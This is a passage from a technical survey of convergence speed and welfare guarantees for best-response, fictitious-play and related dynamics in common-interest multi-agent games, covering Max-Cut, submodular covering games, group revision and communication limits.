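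No order can take more than six switches here, because W is a whole number between 0 and 6 and rises with each switch. For the same reason, the number of switches in any common-interest game is smaller than the number of different values W can take. A team whose score is a whole number from 0 to 100 makes at most 100 switches, however many agents it has. An exponentially long run needs an objective with exponentially many possible values, such as a sum of terms of very different sizes.

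### Runs that are long in every order

Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that, for some weighted networks and starting divisions in Max-Cut, every run of improving switches is exponentially long. Each agent has only two actions, so any improving switch is a best response, and the result therefore holds for best-response dynamics in any order of turns.

If no agent has more than three links, every run ends within order n² switches, but if agents can have four, exponentially long runs are possible. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) reports both results in its survey of earlier work and shows that runs can be exponentially long even on a simple line of agents, if each agent has five actions.

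Their game has 2k + 1 agents. W is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring agents, plus one term for the agent at the start of the line. From one starting profile, the team makes 2^(k+3) − 7 switches before it settles, which is 8,185 switches for 21 agents and 8,388,601 for 41. In every profile before the last, exactly one agent has an improving action, and it has only one, so neither the order of turns nor the rule for choosing among improvements affects the number of switches.

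This game is slow for best-responding agents, but a planner could solve it easily by working along the line and recording, for each action of the current agent, the best total so far. This takes 25 comparisons per link, or about 1,000 for 41 agents.

Other games are hard in a stronger sense. PLS ("polynomial local search") is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum when one can quickly check a solution for better neighbours. Finding an equilibrium of the Max-Cut game is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) proves that the problem is PLS-complete even when each agent has at most five links. Heimann and colleagues list the case of at most four links as still open.

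PLS-completeness limits every possible method, including a central planner's, but only under an assumption. According to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023), no efficient method exists unless every problem in PLS has one. The results on path length need no such assumption. Even if someone found a fast algorithm for all of PLS, best-responding agents would still take exponentially many steps in these games, although the algorithm could find an equilibrium without them.

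### Agents that allow for mistakes

A small change in how agents reason can exponentially increase or decrease the number of steps. Anagnostides and colleagues compare ordinary best response with a variant in which each agent assumes that the others may pick any action by mistake, with a probability so small that it matters only when two actions would otherwise tie.

To make ordinary best response slow, the proof adds two agents to a Max-Cut game with exponentially long runs. Each of these agents chooses "default" or "escape". If either picks default, W is the weight of the cut, as before. If both pick escape, W is a huge reward plus 1 for every Max-Cut agent on the left.

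Suppose both extra agents start on default. Neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there while the other agents go through the exponentially long run. An agent that allows for mistakes sees that escape would be better if the other extra agent happened to pick it too, so it switches. The other then switches to get the full reward, and the remaining agents move to the left. If the two extra agents go first, the team finishes in at most one switch per agent, with far higher welfare.

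In the opposite case, three agents replace each node and choose its side by majority vote. W includes a small penalty for split votes when at least two groups are split. Ordinary best-responders quickly become almost unanimous. No agent in a unanimous group can then change its node's side alone, so the run stops after at most one switch per agent. Agents that allow for mistakes consider what would happen if a groupmate also switched, so they follow the long Max-Cut run, with three switches each time a node changes side.

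Ordinary best response is faster in the second game only because it can stop at a division that moving a single node would improve. The slower variant stops only when no such move remains.

### Fictitious play with only two agents

In fictitious play, where each agent best-responds to the average of the other's past actions, two agents are enough for an extremely long run. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, prove that the time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of actions. Their game has identical payoffs and a single equilibrium. With four actions each, the payoffs are:

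| | Agent 2: action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers from 1 to 7 form a spiral from the bottom left corner to the equilibrium, where the payoff is 7. One agent changes its action at each step from one number to the next. Panageas and colleagues build a larger game by putting a new ring of payoffs around a smaller game and adding 4 to all the smaller game's nonzero payoffs.

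Fictitious play follows the spiral more and more slowly. In round 11 the pair reaches the cell worth 4, where agent 1 plays action 3 and agent 2 plays action 4. Agent 2 could now get 5 from action 2, but it chooses the action that would have earned the most over the whole history, and action 4 has a total of 27 while action 2 has 0. Action 2 catches up by one point per round, so agent 2 waits 27 rounds to switch. Meanwhile, agent 1's current action builds up a total of 136, so the next wait lasts 136 rounds, and the one after that lasts more than 800.

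In the simulation, the switches come in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990. Agents who take turns and respond only to each other's last action would make the same six switches in six turns if agent 1 goes first.

For an even number n of actions, the number of rounds is at least of order 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ when play starts in the corner, regardless of how agents break ties. A uniformly random start hits that corner with probability 1/n², so the lower bound on the expected number of rounds is only a factor of n² smaller. The bound also applies to reaching an approximate equilibrium, but only one in which no agent can gain more than order 1/n⁶ by deviating.

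In the four-action game, the pair earns 6 out of a possible 7 from round 174 until the last switch. This slow run therefore does little harm if the score along the way is what matters.

### Slightly perturbed payoffs

Many of the slow examples depend on a delicate balance between payoffs. In the line game with 41 agents, welfare starts at about 10⁴³, and each of the 8,388,601 switches raises it by exactly 1. Ferguson and colleagues call such worst-case examples fragile and expect collaborating groups to fare similarly if the payoffs vary slightly.

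Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the network and a probability distribution for each link's weight, but no distribution may have a density above some limit φ. Raising φ reduces the randomness, until the adversary can set the weights almost exactly. The weights are then drawn once, before play begins.

Random weights help because they make tiny improvements unlikely. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019) proves that, with high probability, W rises by at least some minimum amount ε in every 5n consecutive switches. Since W lies between −n² and n², a run has at most about 10n³/ε switches. This gives a bound of φ · n^O(√log n) for any network and any order of turns, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

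In *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems*, Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran (2018) prove a polynomial bound of order φn^7.83 on the number of steps for networks that link every pair of agents. Elsässer and Tscheuschner show that the number of steps is also likely to be polynomial if no agent has more than order log n links.

Similar results hold for network coordination games, which *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) defines as networks in which each link is a two-agent common-interest game. Each agent uses one action in all its games. An agent's payoff counts only its own links, but its best responses are the same as if everyone shared the total over all links. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) bounds the expected time of improving switches by order

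m^(4Δ+6) · n · L² · φ,

where L is the number of links and Δ is the largest number of links any agent has. If m and Δ stay fixed, this is polynomial in the size of the network. It covers the line game, where perturbing all the payoffs would therefore remove the exponential growth.

These bounds describe growth and are of little use for estimating actual running times. For the line game, the factor m^(4Δ+6) alone is 5¹⁴, or about 6 billion, which is more than the number of steps in the whole unperturbed run with 41 agents. For 100 agents, n^7.83 is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Real runs may be much shorter than the bounds, as they typically are when the whole payoff table is random.

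Perturbation doesn't make every slow process fast. If up to three agents may switch together, perturbed Max-Cut can still take more than polynomially many steps, according to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*. This is evidence that perturbation helps groups less than it helps single agents. The theorems showing that perturbation helps also need independent randomness in every weight or payoff, which an objective built from a few shared parameters wouldn't have. Small perturbations probably wouldn't speed up fictitious play in the spiral game either. Each new action there beats the old one by a full point, so the spiral would remain and the waits would be about as long.

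### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A team can avoid very long runs by ignoring small gains. Suppose agents switch only when switching raises W by more than ε. If W ranges from 0 to 1, they make fewer than 1/ε switches, so at most 99 when ε is 0.01. They stop at an ε-equilibrium, a profile at which no agent can gain more than ε by switching alone. This works for every common-interest game with bounded welfare, but ε has to be reasonably large relative to the range of W to keep runs short. In the line game, the starting profile is already an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1.

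Agents can also reach an approximate equilibrium when they all move at once, if they randomise and take small enough steps. Anagnostides and colleagues include a standard proof for gradient ascent, in which every agent shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that raises expected welfare. Within order 1/ε² steps, the team reaches a profile at which no agent can gain more than ε. The faster the slope of W changes, the smaller the steps must be, and the constant in the bound also depends on that rate.

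Agents can have little to gain from changing strategy and still be far from any exact equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games with 4k + 1 agents in which, even for ε of order 1/2^(2^k), some ε-equilibrium differs from every exact equilibrium by one half in at least one agent's probabilities. With 21 agents, this happens even when ε is around one in four billion.

*Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) covers a much simpler case. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which also benefits its neighbours. Its best response is found by subtracting s times its neighbours' total effort from 1, or is 0 if the result is negative, where s measures how much the neighbours' effort replaces its own. The agents have their own payoffs, so this is not a common-interest game, but it is strategically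 equivalent to a potential game. Effort is continuous, so the argument that counts profiles doesn't apply.

With five agents in a line and s just below 1, the only equilibrium has agents 1, 3 and 5 at full effort and the other two at zero. Agents move one at a time in random order, and the order determines how fast they reach the equilibrium. Some orders begin with only agents 2 and 4 active. Agent 3 then has no reason to contribute, while agents 1 and 2 slowly adjust to each other, as do agents 4 and 5. At s = 0.99, a pair needs about 69 alternating moves to halve its distance from its resting point. Agents 2 and 4 contribute little enough for agent 3 to become active only when both pairs are nearly at rest. The team then moves to the equilibrium.

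In 10,000 simulated runs, 20.89% were slow in this way, and many others converged quickly. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that such delays occur with probability at least 2/25, and that they become arbitrarily long as s approaches 1. A simulation that stops once no agent wants to change by more than some tolerance can end during the delay and report the wrong agents as active.

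## Worst-case guarantees on welfare when agents take turns

Slow convergence does less harm if welfare is high along the way. For a large class of objectives, agents who take turns reach nearly half the best possible welfare within about two turns each, even in games where they need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

The class consists of monotone, submodular objectives. Monotone means that an extra contribution never lowers W. Submodular means that contributions have diminishing returns, so a contribution never adds more when others are already contributing than it would without them. We also assume that any agent may take nothing, and that W is 0 when every agent takes nothing. Covering games meet these conditions.

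Max-Cut can be rewritten as a covering game. Each link has a left token and a right token, each worth the link's weight. An agent on the left takes the left tokens of all its links, and an agent on the right takes the right tokens. A link whose ends are on different sides then contributes twice its weight to welfare, and any other link contributes its weight once, so welfare is the weight of the cut plus the total weight of all the links. Adding a constant doesn't change anyone's best response, so the exponentially long runs from the Max-Cut literature are also runs of this covering game. But welfare is at least half of the maximum as soon as every agent has picked a side, and it stays at or above that level for the rest of the run.

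### About half the optimum after two turns each

Suppose that at each step one of the n agents is picked at random and best-responds. Let a be the current profile and o the best profile, with welfare OPT. Write a₋ᵢ for the current profile with agent i taking nothing, and (oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the current profile with only agent i switched to its action in o.

If the agents join the current profile one at a time, their additions sum to W(a). By diminishing returns, each agent adds at least as much on joining as it would if it came last. The last-place contributions W(a) − W(a₋ᵢ) therefore sum to at most W(a), which gives

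Σ W(a₋ᵢ) ≥ (n − 1) W(a).

Now imagine that the agents could carry out their actions in o on top of those in a. Welfare would rise from W(a) to at least OPT, because W is monotone. Each action oᵢ adds at least as much to the smaller profile a₋ᵢ as it adds in this imagined pile-up, so

Σ [W(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(a₋ᵢ)] ≥ OPT − W(a).

Adding the two inequalities gives Σ W(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ OPT + (n − 2) W(a). Agent i's best response is at least as good as oᵢ, and each agent moves with probability 1/n. If W(t) is the welfare after step t, then

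E[W(t+1)] ≥ OPT/n + (1 − 2/n) · E[W(t)].

At an equilibrium welfare stays the same whoever moves, and the inequality reduces to W ≥ OPT/2. Before equilibrium, any shortfall below OPT/2 shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 2/n per step, in expectation. So from any starting profile,

E[W(t)] ≥ ½ (1 − (1 − 2/n)^t) · OPT.

With ten agents, the guaranteed welfare is about 34% of the optimum after 5 steps, 45% after 10, 49% after 20 and 50% at equilibrium. With 100 agents, it takes about 200 steps to reach 49%. The number of steps needed to reach a given percentage grows in proportion to the number of agents.

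Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, credit Vetta with the result that equilibria in a wide class of submodular games reach at least half of the optimum. In 2004, Mirrokni and Vetta showed that if each agent's payoff is what it adds to welfare, one round of turns from any starting point reaches at least a third of the optimum. Such payoffs produce the same best responses as a shared objective. If the round takes the team from a to b, an argument like the one above gives 2W(b) ≥ OPT − W(a). Welfare can't fall during the round, so W(a) ≤ W(b) and W(b) is at least OPT/3. If the team starts from nothing, W(a) is 0 and the guarantee is one half.

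Starting from nothing, a fixed rotation therefore has a slightly better welfare guarantee after n steps than random turns. When one of ten agents is chosen at random at each step, about 35% on average haven't moved after 10 steps.

Goemans and colleagues state that when turns are random, expected welfare gets arbitrarily close to half of the optimum, and that with more steps this also holds with high probability. They omit the proof, but their main lemma uses the same comparison with the best profile.

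They also show that welfare depends heavily on what the agents maximise. In one of their games, each of n agents can act responsibly, which adds 1 to welfare, or choose a selfish action. The selfish actions together add only slightly more than 1, however many agents choose them. Welfare is monotone and submodular, but under private payoffs an agent's best response is always some selfish action. Even if the agents start at the best profile, they are all selfish after one turn each, and welfare has dropped by a factor of almost n. It never recovers, although the game's Nash equilibria, in which agents randomise, are nearly optimal. This can't happen with a shared objective, because no turn lowers welfare.

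### More rounds don't improve the guarantee

Konda and colleagues study fixed rotation from a start at which nobody has taken anything. Welfare is a sum over resources, and a resource used by j agents is worth w(j). They measure how strongly returns diminish by the curvature

C = 1 − lim (w(j+1) − w(j)) / w(1), as j goes to infinity.

The curvature C is 0 if every agent on a resource adds as much as the first, ½ if each later agent adds half as much as the first, and 1 if the additions shrink to zero. It is a coarse measure because it doesn't depend on how quickly they shrink. C is 1 in a covering game, where the second agent on a resource adds nothing, but it is also 1 when defenders each protect a target with probability one half, even though the second defender adds half as much as the first.

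With the shared objective, the welfare guarantee for resources with curvature up to C is 1/(1 + C), whether the agents play one round or many. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* that the first round is the standard greedy algorithm, in which each agent in turn makes the best addition to what is already there. Later rounds can't lower welfare, but in the worst case they don't raise it either.

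A line of n agents shows why. Agent j can do either main task j, worth 1, or both main task j − 1 and a bonus task, worth C, that only it can do. Agent 1's alternative is only its bonus task. The second agent to do a main task adds 1 − C. Agent 1 goes first and does task 1. For agent 2, doing task 2 adds 1, and the alternative adds (1 − C) + C, which is also 1. Each later agent faces the same tie. If they all choose their own main tasks, the total is n, and the team is at an equilibrium after one round. If every agent had chosen the alternative, they would have completed n − 1 main tasks and n bonus tasks, for a total of n − 1 + nC. With 100 agents and C = ½, the team scores 100 when it could have scored 149.

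In practice, most of the gain probably comes early. Konda and colleagues simulated 100 random problems in which 20 agents defended 30 targets, and found almost no change after the second round.

### Giving agents a different objective from the team's

An engineer can sometimes improve the outcome by having each agent maximise something other than W. In the covering game where the team could get stuck at 1.2 out of 2.1, the engineer could credit each agent sharing a resource with half the resource's value, even though the second agent adds nothing to the team's total. Agent 1 still takes B first. Agent 2 then joins it, because half of 1.1 is more than the 0.1 it would get from C. Welfare after the first round is 1.1, lower than the 1.2 under the shared objective. But in the second round agent 1 moves to A, which gives it 1 instead of 0.55, and the team reaches 2.1.

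Konda and colleagues derive the best welfare guarantee such designs can achieve when the designer knows how resources are valued but not which game the agents will face. No design guarantees more than 1 − C/2 after any fixed number of rounds, and the best design for a single round achieves this. In the limit of infinitely many rounds, the best guarantee is 1 − C/e.

| Curvature C | Shared objective, any number of rounds | Best design, fixed number of rounds | Best design, in the limit |
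|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |

When curvature is 1, then, redesigning the objective doesn't improve the guarantee at any fixed deadline. The guarantee stays at 1 − C/2 however late the deadline, yet is higher in the limit, because agents with a redesigned objective can lower welfare when they move. In one of the examples behind the bound, two agents stay at an equilibrium until the last round. One then breaks a tie by moving onto the other's resource. The other would move away on its next turn, but the deadline has passed. Such a game exists for every deadline.

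A design that is best in the limit can do very badly early on. For covering problems, the best design for the limit credits successive agents on a resource with about 1, 0.42, 0.25, 0.18 and so on of its value. Konda and colleagues give each agent a choice between a common resource, worth 1, and a private one. Agent i's private resource is worth exactly the credit it would get as the i-th agent on the common one. If every agent breaks ties in favour of the common resource, they all choose it, and welfare after the first round is 1. If they all chose their private resources instead, welfare would be the sum of the credits. The credits shrink roughly like 1/i, so this sum grows without limit as agents join, and the first-round guarantee, as a fraction of the best possible welfare, falls to zero.

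However, welfare after one round falls slowly as the team grows. Working out this example gives about 30% of the optimum with 10 agents, 21% with 100, and 10% with a million. Welfare also recovers quickly. With 100 agents, the first 50 leave for their private resources in the second round, and the team settles at about 92% of the optimum.

A designer can avoid most of the risk of low welfare early on by accepting a slightly lower guarantee in the limit. Under the exact trade-off that Konda and colleagues derive for covering problems, a design that guarantees 60% of the optimal welfare in the limit can still guarantee 43% after one round. A design that guarantees 63% in the limit can guarantee 36% after one round, but raising the limit guarantee to its maximum of 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) reduces the one-round guarantee to zero. In their simulated target problems, the average differences between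 the designs were small.

### Groups that revise together

Another way to improve on one half is to let several agents choose their actions jointly. Ferguson and colleagues call a profile a k-strong equilibrium if no group of up to k agents can raise W by changing their actions together. An ordinary equilibrium is the case k = 1, and when k = n only the profiles that maximize W qualify. A common-interest game always has a k-strong equilibrium, because a profile that maximizes W meets the definition for every k.

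To bound welfare at these equilibria, they use a condition called smoothness. Take any two profiles a and a′, and let a randomly drawn group of k agents switch from a to its part of a′. The game is smooth with parameters λ and μ if the average welfare after the switch is at least

λ W(a′) − μ W(a).

Let a be a k-strong equilibrium and a′ the best profile. No group of up to k agents can gain by switching, so W(a) ≥ λ OPT − μ W(a), and welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the optimum. The earlier calculation for single agents has this form with λ = 1/n and μ = 2/n − 1, which gives a ratio of one half.

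For resource allocation games, Ferguson and colleagues use a linear program to compute the exact guarantee for each k. The program has on the order of n³ constraints, far fewer than the number of group deviations one would otherwise have to check. The guarantee rises with group size in the four kinds of resource allocation problem they plot.

They also bound welfare along the way. If a random group of k agents best-responds at each step, they prove that expected welfare, averaged over the first T steps, is at least

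(T − 1)/(2T) · λ/(1 + μ) · OPT.

For long runs this is half of the equilibrium guarantee. The factor of one half comes from the end of the proof, which shows that if expected welfare is below λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum at one step, it is at least that high at the next. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that at least every other step meets the bound.

Welfare never falls when groups maximise the shared objective, so expected welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum at every step from the first onwards. The average over any number of steps therefore meets the same bound, without the factor (T − 1)/(2T).

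This argument, like the original proof, requires μ to be zero or positive, which is part of their definition of smoothness. For single agents with a submodular objective, μ = 2/n − 1 is negative as soon as there are three agents. A low value at one step then no longer forces a high value at the next. The recursion from the start of this section still applies, and averaging it over T steps gives

average welfare ≥ ½ (1 − (n − 2)/(2T)) · OPT.

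The subtracted term is a start-up cost, which becomes small once T is much larger than n.

Some such term is unavoidable. If 100 agents each have a private task worth 1 and none has started, welfare is 1 after one step and 1.99 on average after two, because the same agent may be picked twice. The average over both steps is about 1.5 out of 100. A corollary in the paper by Ferguson and colleagues applies their bound to all resource allocation problems, using the exact equilibrium guarantee. It would give at least 12.5 for this game, so it can't hold for very short runs. For single agents in covering problems, where the exact equilibrium guarantee is one half, the start-up version implies the corollary's bound once T is at least n − 3.

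Larger groups shorten the start-up period. Repeating the calculation for randomly drawn groups of k agents gives

E[W(t+1)] ≥ (k/n) · OPT + (1 − 2k/n) · E[W(t)].

If half the team revises jointly, μ is zero and a single step guarantees half of the optimum in expectation, whatever the starting profile.

That step may require many evaluations. With ten actions per agent, a group of five has 100,000 joint actions to compare. Ten agents moving one at a time could take 20 turns, using only 200 evaluations, and be guaranteed 49%. Larger groups are therefore a poor way to get to one half quickly, but they can reach better equilibria afterwards.

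Ferguson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations with 25 agents and 100 resources, with 100 runs for each group size from one to five. Larger groups did better per revision, both early and late. Small groups reached moderate welfare with fewer evaluations of W, but large groups reached high welfare much more regularly. The guarantee of one half doesn't apply to these simulations because their objective was not monotone. A resource with x agents was worth x·e^(−x/5) times its value, which peaks at five agents and then falls.

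Confirming that no group can improve is costly too. A team of 25 has 53,130 groups of five, and with ten actions each, checking them all takes about 5 billion evaluations. In the worst case, the total number of evaluations before the team settles is of order

mⁿ · (1/(1 − 1/m))^k,

where m is the number of actions per agent. With ten actions, going from single agents to groups of five multiplies the already enormous bound by only about 1.5.

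### Without diminishing returns

None of these guarantees survives if agents' contributions can reinforce one another. Suppose two agents can each sweep the floor, which adds 1, or try to lift a heavy box, which is worth 100 if both lift and nothing if only one does:

| | Agent 2 sweeps | Agent 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sweeps | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 lifts | 1 | 100 |

If both agents sweep, either would lower the total by switching to lifting the box alone, so they are at an equilibrium worth 2% of the optimum. Agents who start with no task and take turns choosing one reach this equilibrium directly. Raising the value of the box brings this share arbitrarily close to zero.

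The proof fails at the second inequality, which requires the gains from single switches to add up to at least the gain from switching together. But here, lifting alone adds nothing.

Two agents who revise their actions jointly would lift the box immediately. But if lifting it takes all n agents, even a group of n − 1 gains nothing by trying, so the welfare guarantee remains arbitrarily poor for every group size k below n. A designer therefore needs some idea of how many agents must change together before choosing the group size.

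### Escaping the equilibria near one half

With a submodular objective, an agent at an equilibrium close to the 50% bound loses very little by switching to its part of the best profile. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, use this fact in games with two agents. They scale W so that the optimum is 1, and let a randomly chosen agent pick any action whose payoff is within β of its best-response payoff.

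In the covering game, the equilibrium worth 1.2 doesn't last when β = 0.05. Agent 1 loses only 0.1 by moving from B to A, which is just under 5% of the optimum of 2.1, so it eventually makes this move. If agent 2 moves next, its only acceptable action is B, and the team reaches 2.1. Any switch from there loses at least 1, nearly half of the optimum, so both agents stay.

Singh and Brown prove that if the team settles on a single profile, its welfare exceeds ½ + β. The team may instead keep moving forever within a set of profiles. If that set doesn't contain a best profile, welfare never falls below ½ − β/2, and at least one profile in the set exceeds ½ + β. If it does contain a best profile, welfare never falls below ½ − 3β/2. With β = 0.1, the team either settles above 60% or keeps returning to a profile above 60%, and in the long run it never drops below 35%.

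Ordinary noisy best response gives every action some probability, so even the worst profiles keep recurring. Here, ruling out mistakes that greatly reduce welfare creates a lower bound on welfare. The theorems cover only two agents, and they don't establish how long the team takes to reach the good profiles or what share of its time it spends there.

### Fewer messages between agents

Agents can also avoid bad equilibria by knowing less about one another. In *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) study covering games in which each agent takes exactly one resource, hears from only some of the others, and chooses as if the rest had taken nothing. They assume that the agents could all take different resources and that no agent has two options of equal value.

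If every agent hears all the others and none has taken a resource at the start, they always reach an equilibrium within two rounds of turns. From other starting points it can take more rounds, but not exponentially many. In the covering version of Max-Cut, runs can be exponentially long because agents there take several resources at once.

To choose which links to keep, Collins and colleagues start from a strict equilibrium, one at which every agent would lose by switching. They keep the link from agent j to agent i only if agent i could take agent j's resource and would prefer it to its own. The agent with the most valuable resource may therefore need to hear from nobody, while the others hear only about better options that someone has already taken. With these links, the chosen equilibrium is the only one. In these games the best profile is always a strict equilibrium and can be found efficiently,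 so a planner can start from it and get a network whose only equilibrium is optimal.

In the small covering game, only the link from agent 2 to agent 1 is needed. Agent 2 receives no information and takes B, the more valuable of its two resources. Agent 1 learns of this choice and takes A. Cutting the link from agent 1 to agent 2 raises the welfare of the worst equilibrium from 1.2 to 2.1.

The result is sensitive to the exact set of links. In an example with four agents, adding one link to the minimal network creates a second equilibrium, in which two agents take the same resource and welfare is 2.4 instead of 3. Removing any link destroys the chosen equilibrium. In another example, where information flows in a circle among three agents, there is no equilibrium, and the agents keep switching forever even though they take turns.

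The planner has to know the desired equilibrium before deciding which links to cut. A planner who knows it and can reach the agents could tell each one what to take. The method is probably more useful for deciding in advance which links to protect when communication may fail, such as among drones sent to a disaster area.

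## Worst-case guarantees on welfare when agents move at the same time

The guarantee of one half for agents who take turns doesn't carry over to agents who all revise at once, because each measures its gain against actions the others are about to change.

### Ten agents and one shared resource

In a new example, each of n agents can take either a private resource, worth 1 and available only to that agent, or a shared resource, worth 1.1 in total however many agents take it. Nobody has taken anything at the start, and all agents revise their choices at every step.

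The shared resource is worth more than a private one, so every agent takes it at step 1, and welfare is 1.1. Each agent then sees that the others already cover the shared resource and that taking its own private resource would add 1. They all switch to their private resources, and welfare becomes n. The shared resource is now uncovered and worth 0.1 more than a private one, so they all switch back, and the cycle repeats forever.

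With ten agents, welfare alternates between 1.1 and 10. When welfare is 10, each agent expects its own move to raise it to 10.1, which would happen if that agent moved alone. But all ten move at the same time, so welfare falls to 1.1.

The best possible welfare is 10.1, with one agent on the shared resource and nine on their private ones. Agents who take turns reach this in one round in any order, because the first agent takes the shared resource and all later agents prefer their private ones. Every equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1, but the agents never reach an equilibrium in the simultaneous run.

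On average the team earns 5.55 per step, or 55% of the optimum. If the team acts only once, on the profile it has reached by a deadline, it gets 99% of the optimum after an even number of steps and 11% after an odd number. With 1,000 agents, the worse step of the cycle earns about 0.1% of the optimum.

A single simultaneous step can also cause large losses in games without diminishing returns. Emmons and colleagues generated random common-interest games and started from the best profile in which all agents use the same randomised strategy. They then took the games where agents could improve on this profile by acting differently from one another, made the most harmful arbitrarily small change to the payoffs, and let all agents best-respond at once. The expected payoff fell by 55% to 89% on average, depending on the kind of game.

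The ten-agent cycle ends quickly with inertia, meaning that each agent revises with probability ½ at each step. If all ten start on the shared resource, about five leave at the first step, which raises welfare to about 6, and about half of the rest leave at the next. If exactly one agent is left, the team has reached the optimum and stays there. If the last few leave together, the shared resource is again every agent's best response, and about half of the agents return. The team settles after 4.6 steps on average, and a team of 1,000 settles after about 14.

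Here, the crowd clears more slowly when agents revise with a lower probability. If each of the ten agents revises with probability 1/10, clearing takes about 19 steps. But in the remainder game, a probability of ½ led to very long waits, because the cycle could end only when exactly one agent moved. The best revision probability therefore depends on whether agents can still make progress when several move at once.

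### When each agent chooses only once

In the first step of the example, all agents choose once, at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. Gharesifard and Smith (2017) show in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* that choosing this way always achieves at least 1/n of the optimum if the objective is monotone and submodular.

To prove the bound, let oᵢ again be agent i's action in the best profile. Without information about the others, agent i picks the action worth most on its own, so its pick is worth at least as much as oᵢ alone. By diminishing returns, the separate values of the oᵢ add up to at least OPT, so at least one of them is worth OPT/n or more, and so is that agent's pick. The team's total is at least the value of any single pick, so it is also at least OPT/n. In the ten-agent example, the first step achieves 11% of OPT, and this approaches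 the 10% bound as the value of the shared resource falls towards 1.

Many teams fall between choosing blindly and taking turns with full information. In the model that Gharesifard and Smith use, agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees only some of the earlier choices and treats the unseen agents as having taken nothing. Let two agents be linked if the later one sees the earlier one's choice. If the largest fully linked group has ω agents, the team achieves at least

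1/(n − ω + 2)

of the optimum. For κ separate groups, each fully linked, they also prove a bound of 1/(2κ).

In *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018) prove tighter bounds. They show that performance depends mainly on the largest group whose members decide independently, with no links among them. To measure this, give each agent a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any fully linked group add up to at most 1. Let α\* be the largest total weight that this rule allows. The guarantee γ then satisfies

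1/(α\* + 1) ≤ γ ≤ 1/α\*.

For separate, fully linked groups, α\* is the number of groups. For ten agents in two separate groups of five, the formula with ω gives a guarantee of 1/7 and the formula with κ gives 1/4. Grimsman and colleagues show that the exact guarantee is 1/3. With ten groups of one, α\* is 10 and the guarantee is 1/10 again.

Losing even one link can weaken the guarantee, depending on where the link is. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each take a resource of their own or a common one, agent 3 can take only the common one, and every resource is worth 1. If agents 1 and 2 can't see each other, they may both take the common resource. Agent 3 then adds nothing, and the team gets 1 instead of a possible 3. But if the missing link is between the last two agents to choose, the guarantee stays at one half, because no later agent depends on what they leave free.

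The best design for a limited number of links usually divides the agents into separate groups of nearly equal size. Ten agents can have up to 45 links. Two groups of five need 20 links and guarantee one third of the optimum, and no design with fewer than 44 links guarantees more. The best design with 44 links guarantees one half, the same as using all 45.

### Trading rounds for quality

Agents that don't need to see one another's choices can choose at the same time. Sun, Grimsman and Marden (2020), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Parallel Execution*, use this fact to work out how much welfare a team loses by choosing in fewer rounds. Each of n agents still chooses once, but the team has only q rounds. Agents in the same round choose simultaneously, and each sees the choices from all earlier rounds.

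Let r be n/q, rounded up. The best guarantee that any division into rounds can achieve is 1/r if n − 1 is a multiple of q, and 1/(r + 1) otherwise. For ten agents, this gives:

| Rounds allowed | Best worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 or 4 | 25% |
| 5 to 8 | 33% |
| 9 or 10 | 50% |

Cutting the time from ten rounds to five therefore lowers the guarantee by a third. With five rounds, the ten agents can also form two groups of five. Agents take turns within each group, and the two groups never communicate. This gives the same guarantee with far fewer messages.

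Spreading agents evenly over the rounds gives the best guarantee, even though having most agents go early would let the last ones respond to nearly everyone. For five agents in three rounds, Sun and colleagues show that groups of two, two and one guarantee one third of the optimal welfare, while groups of three, one and one guarantee only a quarter. In one of their covering problems, five agents could have achieved a welfare of 13. They reached 11 by taking turns, 9 in three rounds and 8 in two.

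Simultaneous choices are much less risky if agents can't fully duplicate one another's work. Suppose every action keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its standalone value whatever the others do. Sun and colleagues prove that the best guarantee is then at least

(r − (r − 1)λ) / (r + λ).

If λ is ½, ten agents choosing in one round without seeing each other's choices are guaranteed at least 52% of the optimum, compared with 67% when they take turns. If λ is 1, as in covering games, the single-round lower bound drops to 9%, close to the exact worst case of 10%. A designer may therefore gain more by giving agents partly distinct abilities or territories, where possible, than by adding rounds.

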